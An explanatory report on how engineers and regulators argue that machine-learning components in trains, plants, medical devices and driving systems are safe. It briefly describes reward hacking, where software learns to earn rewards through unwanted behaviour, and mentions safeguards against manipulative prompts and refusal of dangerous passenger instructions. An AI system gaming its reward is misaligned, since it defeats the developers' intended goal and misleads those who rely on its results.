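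n = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 18,400

The figure for human drivers is invented, and a real company would struggle to measure it. Drivers' misjudgements rarely cause accidents, so accident records miss most of them. The company would also have to work out how often a misjudgement by the vehicle leads to an injury, which depends on its speed and on whether people can get out of the way. Without these steps, the company could run a large test and show only that the vehicle meets an arbitrary limit.

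The ALARP argument is less precise. Developers might stop adjusting a network when further changes bring little improvement. That shows this approach has reached its limit, but another type of sensor might still do much better. An assessor should therefore ask which alternatives the company considered, such as a lower speed or a marked walkway.

Retraining the network to remove errors found in the tests supports the ALARP argument, but the company then needs new test data to show that the network meets the fixed limit.

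### Driverless trains

Trains, like cars, have to detect people and obstacles, but they take much longer to stop. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 100 km/h takes about 390 metres to stop, compared with about 55 metres for a car braking at 7 m/s². If someone steps onto the track 200 metres ahead, the train will still be travelling at nearly 70 km/h when it reaches them, even if it starts braking at once.

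Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, review how engineers could argue that a driverless train's perception system is safe. EU railway rules allow three ways to justify a risk, and all are difficult here:

- Follow an accepted code of practice. Thomas and Conrad find no universal code for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. The railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on how to use or certify it.
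- Compare the train with a similar system. Driverless metros usually run on protected tracks, so their safety record says little about open railway lines.
- Estimate the risk explicitly. Analysts have done this for individual driving functions and obtained targets from SIL 1 up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

The German safe.trAIn project, which worked on a driverless regional train, chose a less demanding target than SIL 3. It considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, so the system may fail to respond to one dangerous obstacle in 100. For rarely used functions, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. By the 3/p rule, about 300 independent encounters without a failure would demonstrate with 95% confidence that the system meets this target.

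Whether a 1% failure rate is safe enough depends on how often dangerous obstacles appear. If a train meets one every 10,000 hours, the system will fail to respond about once in a million hours. If obstacles are ten times as common, it will fail about once in 100,000 hours. Thomas and Conrad therefore call for better data on obstacles before the industry sets a target.

Researchers disagree about how well human drivers perform, which makes them difficult to use as a benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite a simple assumption of one error per 1,000 hours and say it would lead to a demanding target. But one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours would be 100 times the SIL 1 limit, so the target is demanding only if the assumption means one error per 1,000 obstacles. Thomas and Conrad also cite an accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

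Some obstacles appear too late for any train to stop, so the 30% figure does not mean that drivers overlook the other 70%. A fair comparison would count only obstacles that a train could still avoid, or measure how early the driver and the system detect each one.

### What evidence would the train's safety case contain?

The safe.trAIn project's safety argument relies on a development process suited to perception, unconventional redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. The project also compiled a "landscape of AI concerns" and derived testable requirements from it.

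Thomas and Conrad also recommend dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many "micro-ODDs". One might be a person in dark clothing beside a curved track at dusk. Engineers would check that the training data include enough examples of each micro-ODD and test the detector on each separately. This replaces a vague requirement to detect people with many specific requirements, and makes it easier to find weaknesses that a good average result would hide.

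Demonstrating the 1% target separately in each of 100 micro-ODDs would take about 30,000 independent encounters instead of 300. Engineers could accept weaker evidence for rare or less dangerous conditions, but they would have to justify this in the safety case. They also have to show that the list of micro-ODDs omits nothing important.

Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach at best a low safety integrity level with these methods. For higher levels, they suggest combining the component with conventional components, different networks, maps and runtime monitors. They do not test these solutions on a train.

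Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* presents a way to analyse such combinations. Engineers commonly use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Zeller's "component fault and deficiency trees" add functional insufficiencies, so a tree for a collision could include both a broken camera and a working network that misses people in glare.

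This helps engineers see whether a safeguard covers both causes. A backup camera would help with the first cause but might be affected by the same glare. Zeller tried the method on a self-driving toy vehicle in an industrial case study. The study shows that engineers can draw and analyse such a tree, but it provides no failure rates for trains.

### Process plants and nuclear sites

In a process plant, emergency functions may have to act only once in several years, which makes their targets easier to test. Suppose a network monitors camera images for leaking gas and closes a valve when it detects a leak. At SIL 2, the whole function must fail in fewer than one in 100 demands. If the network is allowed half of those failures, the developer needs to test it on about 600 independent leaks without a miss.

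No plant should have 600 real leaks, so the developer has to stage or simulate leaks. The assessor then mainly needs to check whether these resemble real ones in size, temperature and background.

False alarms need much more attention than the SIL indicates. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 864,000 a day. Even if the network raises a false alarm in only one image in ten million, it will shut the plant down about every 12 days. Stopping and restarting a plant can itself be dangerous, and operators who lose patience may switch the function off.

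Several EU rules can apply within the same plant. A mixer falls under the Machinery Regulation, so its AI requirements will come from that regulation. AI safety components in pressure equipment, or in equipment for explosive atmospheres, remain directly under the AI Act if the equipment needs third-party assessment. A company that uses the same network in a mixer and in such equipment may need to present its evidence in two ways.

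Nuclear operators have to convince a licensing authority. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery designed for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles on AI. Under these principles, the care needed depends on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI tool that sorts maintenance reports would therefore need less evidence than one that controls a cooling pump.

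In 2023, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation tried a different kind of staging when it ran a pilot "sandbox" with the Environment Agency, in which regulators and industry discussed possible uses of AI before anyone asked for permission. Such discussions can reveal missing evidence while a design is still easy to change, but they do not count as approval of the design.

### What does a safety certificate cover?

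A supplier may advertise an AI camera as "certified to SIL 2". Machinery suppliers also use performance levels, a similar scale from a to e. In either case, the buyer needs to read the scope of the certificate, because it may cover only part of the product:

| What the certificate covers | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The processor and its basic software | The network's calculations run correctly | Whether the network recognises people |
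| A conventional monitor | The machine stops if, for example, the camera loses power | People whom a working network misses |
| The development process | The company followed suitable procedures | How often the network is wrong |
| The complete detection function | The camera detects people at the stated rate in the stated conditions | Use in other conditions |

Only a certificate for the complete function would support a claim that the camera detects people reliably enough for SIL 2. Even then, the buyer should check which version of the network the assessor tested.

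The new EU rules will make partial certificates more common. Certificates issued under the old machinery directive remain valid until they expire, but the products must also meet any new requirements that apply. According to the European Commission, manufacturers can get a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, only cybersecurity or both. A machine could therefore have separate certificates for its brakes and its person detector, even if neither assessor examined how well the two work together.

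A manufacturer does not need a new third-party assessment just because it installs a certified learned component in a machine, but it must still assess how the parts interact. For example, if the assessor tested a person detector at a height of 1.5 metres and the manufacturer mounts it near the floor on a vehicle, the detector may have only people's legs in view. The detector's certificate would still be valid, but the vehicle's safety case would need new evidence.

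## What evidence do regulators need for AI in medical devices?

Machinery standards limit how often a safety function may fail, because the worker it protects gains nothing from the failure. A patient at risk from a medical device usually also stands to benefit from it. Regulators accept scanners that expose people to radiation, and they may accept software that misses some tumours, if patients are better off with the device than without it. Manufacturers therefore need clinical evidence of this benefit as well as engineering evidence.

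### How medical standards treat risk

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, manufacturers analyse hazards and reduce risks much as other industries do, using warnings and training only as a last resort. They then weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits.

Suppose software for reading mammograms finds two more cancers per 1,000 women but leads to ten more unnecessary biopsies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much patients benefit from earlier treatment and how much harm a biopsy does. It takes clinical studies to measure these effects, because a failure rate doesn't include them.

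IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, grades software by the worst harm it could contribute to:

| Class | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| A | No injury |
| B | Injury, but not a serious one |
| C | Death or serious injury |

The class determines how thoroughly developers must design, document and test the software. Unlike a SIL, it sets no limit on dangerous failures per hour. A safeguard outside the software can lower the class, even if it is a clinical procedure such as a doctor checking each result. If the doctor rarely notices errors, the developer may have underestimated the risk and done too little design, documentation and testing.

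A companion guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. But the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator, MHRA, found no consensus on how risk management should deal with problems such as invented facts or gradually declining performance.

### Where medicine already uses safety cases

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case for a new pump. It does not generally expect one for AI devices.

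England's National Health Service (NHS) uses safety cases much more widely. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two mandatory standards for health IT, including software that supports clinical decisions. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 places similar duties on hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Suppliers provide a clinical safety case report and a hazard log under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements.

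Splitting the work this way makes sense because the same software can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. A manufacturer can show that its software calculates doses correctly, but only the hospital can check that its records give patients' weights in kilograms. NHS England consulted on revising both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, partly to keep up with changes in technology.

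### How does the FDA allow a model to change?

The FDA has three main routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, manufacturers show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

Retraining a model often changes a device enough to require a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and the FDA reviews them together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

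| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it happens automatically, and whether it applies to every device or only to some sites |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks |

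One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, may be lower than the original device's by no more than a fixed margin.

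The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, which puts the limit at 87%. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 episodes, or 89.5%, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 87.5%. That is above the limit, so if false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission. If the model had detected 179 of 200 episodes, its sensitivity would also be 89.5%, but the lower end of the interval would be about 85% and the update would fail.

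Comparing each update with the original device matters. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points of sensitivity could reduce it from 90% to 80%.

In the FDA's example of a forbidden change, the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. Its sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability but needs a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Staff might also respond differently to a prediction, for instance by treating a patient who would have remained stable.

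A planned change can also require a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. For example, the FDA would have to review a planned retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings if the manufacturer had to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that this version still includes example scenarios.

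The FDA's broader guidance has moved more slowly. In January 2025 the agency published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what to submit for an AI device and how to manage the device throughout its life. It put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance plans for 2026. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the head of the FDA's device centre still planned to issue it. The FDA has also published a discussion paper on generative AI, but the paper does not set policy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*.

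The FDA can set binding requirements for a particular type of device. For software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, it requires clinical performance testing before sale and a plan for managing performance afterwards.

### How EU device law and the AI Act combine

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher.

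Under the AI Act's product rule, a medical AI system that needs that assessment is also high-risk, so most diagnostic AI will qualify when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply in August 2028. The manufacturer can use one technical file and one assessment for both the AI Act and device law. The AI Act adds duties such as automatic logging, and device law still requires clinical evidence.

The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plan. If a manufacturer specifies a change at the first assessment, making that change later does not count as a substantial modification under the Act. The manufacturer must still check whether device law requires the notified body to approve the change.

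In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. The EU has since made this change for machinery.

### What the UK's AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the MHRA and manufacturers examine problems that existing rules do not settle. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025.

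One of them, SmartGuideline, answers medical questions with a language model that first looks up official clinical guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, its answers contained no fabrications, while a baseline model produced 23. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as one in 145 questions, so MHRA wants manufacturers to keep looking for such errors after release.

In another project, Philips used one language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports and a second to help judge their quality. The MHRA warned that the second model might share the first one's errors and reinforce them. The same problem arises when two pedestrian detectors both fail in fog.

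Seven more products took part in the second phase of MHRA's AI Airlock. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It is supposed to document what was said, but a language model may add a diagnosis that no one mentioned. Output that may have fallen outside the intended purpose appeared in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and in 20% with them.

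One safeguard, designed to block manipulative prompts, worked well in the laboratory but had no significant effect in real use, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate the system. The other, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies ran and analysed all these tests themselves.

The second phase also showed that it is hard to decide when a decline in performance should trigger action. With 100,000 notes before an update and 100,000 after it, a fall in accuracy from 99.0% to 98.9% would be statistically significant, but it might not matter to patients. For a rare eye disease with 50 patients in each group, a fall from 90% to 80% could matter a great deal without being statistically significant. The MHRA therefore wants thresholds based on clinical importance as well as statistics.

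At the time of the tests, UK law had no formal provision for predetermined change control plans. Draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce them, but only for devices that an independent approved body oversees.

### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to judge. The AI Clinician recommends doses of both. Its developers used the records of 17,083 intensive care patients to train it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. The reward originally depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

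Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to this system. Using expert opinion and published research, they defined four hazardous decisions and looked for them in 984,269 recorded data points:

| Hazardous decision | Situations in the data | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
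| B: the maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: no fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.9% |
| D: the maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended decisions A, B and D significantly less often than clinicians took them. The difference for C, which had far fewer situations, was not significant. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although many concerned the same patient, so it probably overstated the certainty of these results.

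The comparison partly measures how closely doctors and software followed the researchers' rules, so the clinicians' high rates do not mean that they were wrong half the time. Decision A was more common for patients who were otherwise less ill, whose doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Others needed unusually high blood pressure, such as after bleeding around the brain.

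Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The totals were:

| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The clinicians' counts for the four decisions add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total. Some decisions may belong to two categories, but the difference could also come from a misprint.

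The retrained system still made almost 19,000 recommendations that its developers considered hazardous. A penalty makes such recommendations less likely but does not rule them out. All four hazards depend on measured values and doses, so a short conventional program could block every recommendation that matches one of them and leave the decision to the doctor. This is the doer/checker design used in cars. The checker here would not need a neural network, but it would catch only hazards that someone had written down.

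The researchers also estimated how much reward each approach would earn. The retrained system scored 90, the original 99.5 and the clinicians 0. These estimates do not show how many patients would survive, because they come from old records and the retrained system's score includes the penalties. Festor and colleagues did not assess patient outcomes or test the system in a hospital, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

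In 2021, Yan Jia and colleagues built a safety case around another hazard in AI sepsis treatment, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. Checking each decision on its own could miss this hazard, because the old and new doses might both be acceptable.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) studied how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected the doses that 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for simulated cases. The suggestions strongly influenced the doctors' prescriptions, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. A safety case for the AI Clinician therefore has to cover what happens when a doctor follows bad advice.

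Evidence from patients is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most research on AI for managing fluids in sepsis uses past records, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

Software that only warns of sepsis has had more testing, and results differ widely between systems. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one system, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. Patients whose clinicians responded quickly may have differed in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole reduction. Independent researchers found that another widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 88%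 of its alerts were false.

### How well do companies test AI devices before sale?

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half of the devices it reviewed. For another quarter, the manufacturer stated that it had done no such studies. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women.

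*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* attributes much of the lack of patient-outcome testing to the 510(k) route. A new device can qualify by resembling an older one, which may have qualified the same way, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

Not every device needs a trial that measures survival. For software that only measures heart volume faster than a technician can, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. Software that recommends treatment needs much more evidence, because acting on an accurate prediction may not help the patient.

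Two studies have examined whether poorly tested devices are more likely to be recalled:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with missing evidence | 2.8 times the odds of recall without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the rate of recall if information on clinical studies was missing (0.84 to 3.52) |

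Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43% of recalls happened within a year of clearance. They suggest that clearance could expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker link between clinical studies and fewer recalls. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlap widely. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combine software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone, so some of the recalls may have had little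 to do with AI.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of safety. A broken machine is easy to notice, but a missed tumour may not be discovered until years later, and nobody may connect it with the software. A low recall rate can therefore reflect good devices or poor monitoring.

### Does a clinician in the loop make a device safe?

Manufacturers often argue that an AI error will do no harm because a clinician makes the final decision. Suppose software misses 5% of tumours and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their misses are independent and the radiologist examines every scan carefully, together they miss 0.5%. If the radiologist accepts the software's "no tumour" without really looking in 80% of cases, they miss much more:

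5% × (80% + 20% × 10%) = 4.1%

This is still better than the radiologist alone, so the software may be worth using. But a safety case that assumed independent checks would have understated the misses by a factor of eight. The understatement would be even larger if some scans were difficult for both the software and the radiologist.

The AI Airlock pilot found early signs of such over-reliance. The company Newton's Tree monitored how often staff at two NHS hospital sites agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays, in a trial that did not affect patient care. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed about the same in Leeds. The four readers in Glasgow were trainees who often worked at night or early in the morning. In Leeds, three of the four readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours.

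These were interim results from 180 reports, and a single reader could have caused the trend. Agreement can also rise because readers learn when the software is right. To tell the difference, the company could include some deliberately wrong AI readings in a test and count how many the readers correct.

Participants in the Airlock expected doctors to check TORTUS's notes less carefully as they came to trust it, so good performance may lead doctors to miss more errors. TORTUS achieved a precision of 98.9% in real use, which leaves about 11 errors in every 1,000 items. If doctors correct 90% of these errors at first but only half later, the number remaining per 1,000 items rises from about one to between five and six, even though the software is unchanged. To detect this, the MHRA suggests monitoring how long doctors spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them.

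Recall data also show problems with how people use devices. Ren and colleagues found reports of such problems for 31 products, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of them. The estimated recall rate was 3.3 times as high for products with such reports as for those without, though the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7.

Some manufacturers want to reduce the clinician's role in stages. DeepX, which makes software for assessing possible skin cancers, explored whether a predetermined change control plan could cover this. MHRA noted that removing a clinician's confirmation can change a device's risk, and even its class, although the model stays the same. As with supervised forklifts, good results may partly reflect the clinician's corrections. To remove the confirmation, the manufacturer would therefore first have to record the software's answers before clinicians change them, and later find out which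 were right.

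## Can the method cover end-to-end and general-purpose models?

A stop-sign detector has one narrow task, so its developers can set a limit on its errors and compare its output with human-drawn labels. Some companies now use end-to-end driving models instead, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Others add a vision-language model, a general-purpose model trained on large collections of images and text. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of interpreting a police officer's hand signals after a collision.

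The York researchers wrote AMLAS for supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. Several of its stages are much harder to apply to an end-to-end model:

| AMLAS stage | Stop-sign detector | End-to-end driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | It must find the sign in 95% of frames | The network may not report signs at all, so the requirement has to describe how the car drives |
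| Data | The team checked five data requirements | A developer who starts from another company's model may not know what that model learned from |
| Verification | Testers compare its boxes with labels | Several different paths may be safe, so there is no single right answer |
| Deployment | Engineers can see that it missed a sign | Engineers can see what the car did, but not whether it overlooked a person or misjudged their movement |

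Testing also requires more data. In BMW's published example, analysing three independent sensor channels separately reduced the data needed about a hundredfold. A single network has no separate channels, so the developer has to test the whole car.

### AMLAS-RL and learning by trial and error

Developers often train driving models partly by reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning.

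The main changes are in the requirements and the data. A single action, such as turning left, is rarely safe or unsafe by itself, so the requirements cover whole sequences of actions. If the component controls the entire vehicle, its requirements are the vehicle's own safety requirements. The software also generates its own data by acting, so separate plans for training, the developers' tests and independent verification replace the three data sets. The developers don't see the verification plan. The team now has to show that the simulator is accurate and covers the operating conditions.

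The development log must include the reward function, because software can learn to earn rewards through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

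| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The York researchers conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to the data stage to revise the three plans.

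Even the random tests support less than the researchers conclude. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and 65%. An average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that each mission stays below 20, because the average would be the same if half the missions spent 31 time steps there and the rest spent none.

Two of the published formulas also appear to contain errors. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions, and the formula for reaching the goal refers to the state for hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software was correct, but an assessor would have to check the code.

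No version of the vehicle passed verification, so the researchers could describe the deployment stage but not carry it out. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. Until then, AMLAS-RL has no worked example of moving from simulator to real world. An earlier project applied three AMLAS stages to a reinforcement-learning component on a physical research vehicle, the Quanser QCar, but only after the component had been built.

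### Driving models that take instructions

If a car understands language, a passenger can ask it to do something dangerous, such as reverse while someone is standing behind it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, address this hazard with a method called RAISE. Their example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces both driving actions and comments on them.

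Ordinary hazard analysis covers what can go wrong. RAISE adds "safe events", in which the car should do as the passenger asks. Yu and colleagues use nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, to create two GSN patterns. The "Reject Instruction" pattern is for arguing that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the "Accept Adequate Instructions" pattern is for arguing that it follows safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Which pattern applies to an instruction depends on the situation, since overtaking may be safe on an empty straight road but deadly just before a bend.

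SimLingo drives only in CARLA, a simulator, so nobody has yet tried the patterns on a real car. The goals also lack numbers, so a car counts as "able to reject dangerous instructions" whether it rejects 60% of them or 99.99%. Even if the goal set a minimum rate, the test instructions would have to represent how passengers talk, and people can phrase a request in endless ways. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately manipulative instructions to later work.

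None of the five system functions in the hazard analysis is collision avoidance as such. The patterns are therefore most useful as one branch of a larger safety case, which would also have to show that the car drives safely when nobody is giving it instructions.

### Templates for general-purpose models

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look beyond driving in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The researchers, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases for AI. They argue that traditional cases rely on a fixed specification and a stable version of the system. But developers of general-purpose models discover many capabilities only after training, and a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that use it.

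Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence that such cases use, and provide templates for combining them. They also offer patterns for four recurring problems:

- Discovery: developers test the model to find out what it can do, then revise their claims.
- Marginal risk: nobody knows the right answer, so developers compare the model with the people or system it would replace.
- Continuous evolution: a change to the model triggers a review of the evidence.
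- Thresholds: developers or regulators accept the risk if a measurement stays within a set limit.

The marginal-risk pattern suits driving, where companies already compare their cars with human drivers. However, Lee and colleagues note that many of the existing systems used as baselines never received formal certification. Showing that a new system is no less safe than the old one is reassuring only if someone has measured how safe the old one was.

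The pattern for continuous evolution matters most when a car relies on another company's vision-language model. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work because the manufacturer decides when to retrain. A carmaker can't decide when a supplier updates a model that the supplier hosts, so it would have to install a fixed copy in the car or treat each update as a new version with no operating record.

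Lee and colleagues applied their approach to a real but non-physical system that helps a government evaluate tenders. A mistake can waste public money, but people usually have time to correct it before anyone is hurt. A carmaker using the templates would still have to supply the evidence that matters most on the road, including evidence of how quickly the model responds and how often it fails in representative traffic.

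### The argument for judging behaviour

Some developers, most prominently the London company Wayve, think the safety case for an end-to-end model should concentrate on how the vehicle behaves. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says more data alone will not remove a model's errors. He wants a design that learns end to end but also supports a "robust behavioral safety case".

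Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve's engineers consider pre-programmed safety rules brittle, because nobody can write rules for every unusual situation. Wayve's system produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths, so it is not completely opaque.

Two joint projects with the University of Warwick show what such an argument might contain. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, apply their Assurance 2.0 template to the development of an end-to-end driving system. They divide requirements, testing and post-deployment into 15 activities and examine each from six angles: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. None of the resulting 90 branches requires anyone to interpret the network's internal signals.

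This structure helps a reviewer notice missing work, but much of it concerns how the company operates. The claim that the vehicle is safe still depends on a side claim that its requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end model, those requirements must describe good driving in general, which is much harder than specifying a stop-sign detector.

The other project, OASISS, checks the scenarios that developers use for training and testing, whatever the system's design. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps:

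1. Completeness: the data must cover the conditions the car may meet, including some outside its operational design domain (ODD). A car for London needs snowy scenarios even if its developers did not design it to drive in snow.
2. Representativeness: the data must reflect how often each condition occurs.
3. Acceptability: developers may explain why the system is safe even though it does not meet some of the requirements.

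Representative data contain few examples of rare conditions. If it snows in 1% of scenarios, a set of 10,000 includes only about 100 with snow, too few to demonstrate a low failure rate in snow. A developer could also use the third step to excuse serious gaps unless an independent assessor judges the explanation. Even excellent data don't show what the network learned from them.

Published results don't yet fill these gaps. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public evidence for end-to-end models still consists of benchmark scores. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need runtime monitors or limits, which developers can add without giving up end-to-end learning.

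Operating data could eventually provide stronger evidence. In September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides with Uber in London. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars' private-hire licences require a human driver, and that Britain's new permit route for driverless services remains unused. Because these rides are supervised, Wayve would also need to report how often drivers intervened, as with Tesla's supervised system.

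### The argument for inspectable outputs

Behavioural evidence does not satisfy everyone who has to rely on these systems. Nissan plans to use Wayve's technology in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

As a compromise, Waymo trains its driving model end to end but also has it output explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If the model's output includes a pedestrian on a crossing and a path through them, the layer can block that path. Waymo uses its vision-language model only for slower reasoning, because it has found such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space.

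Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, goes further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the company's scale. Waymo has published no figures for this comparison, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who presented OASISS to the UN working party on automated vehicles, told Reuters that he would not call either technology safer.

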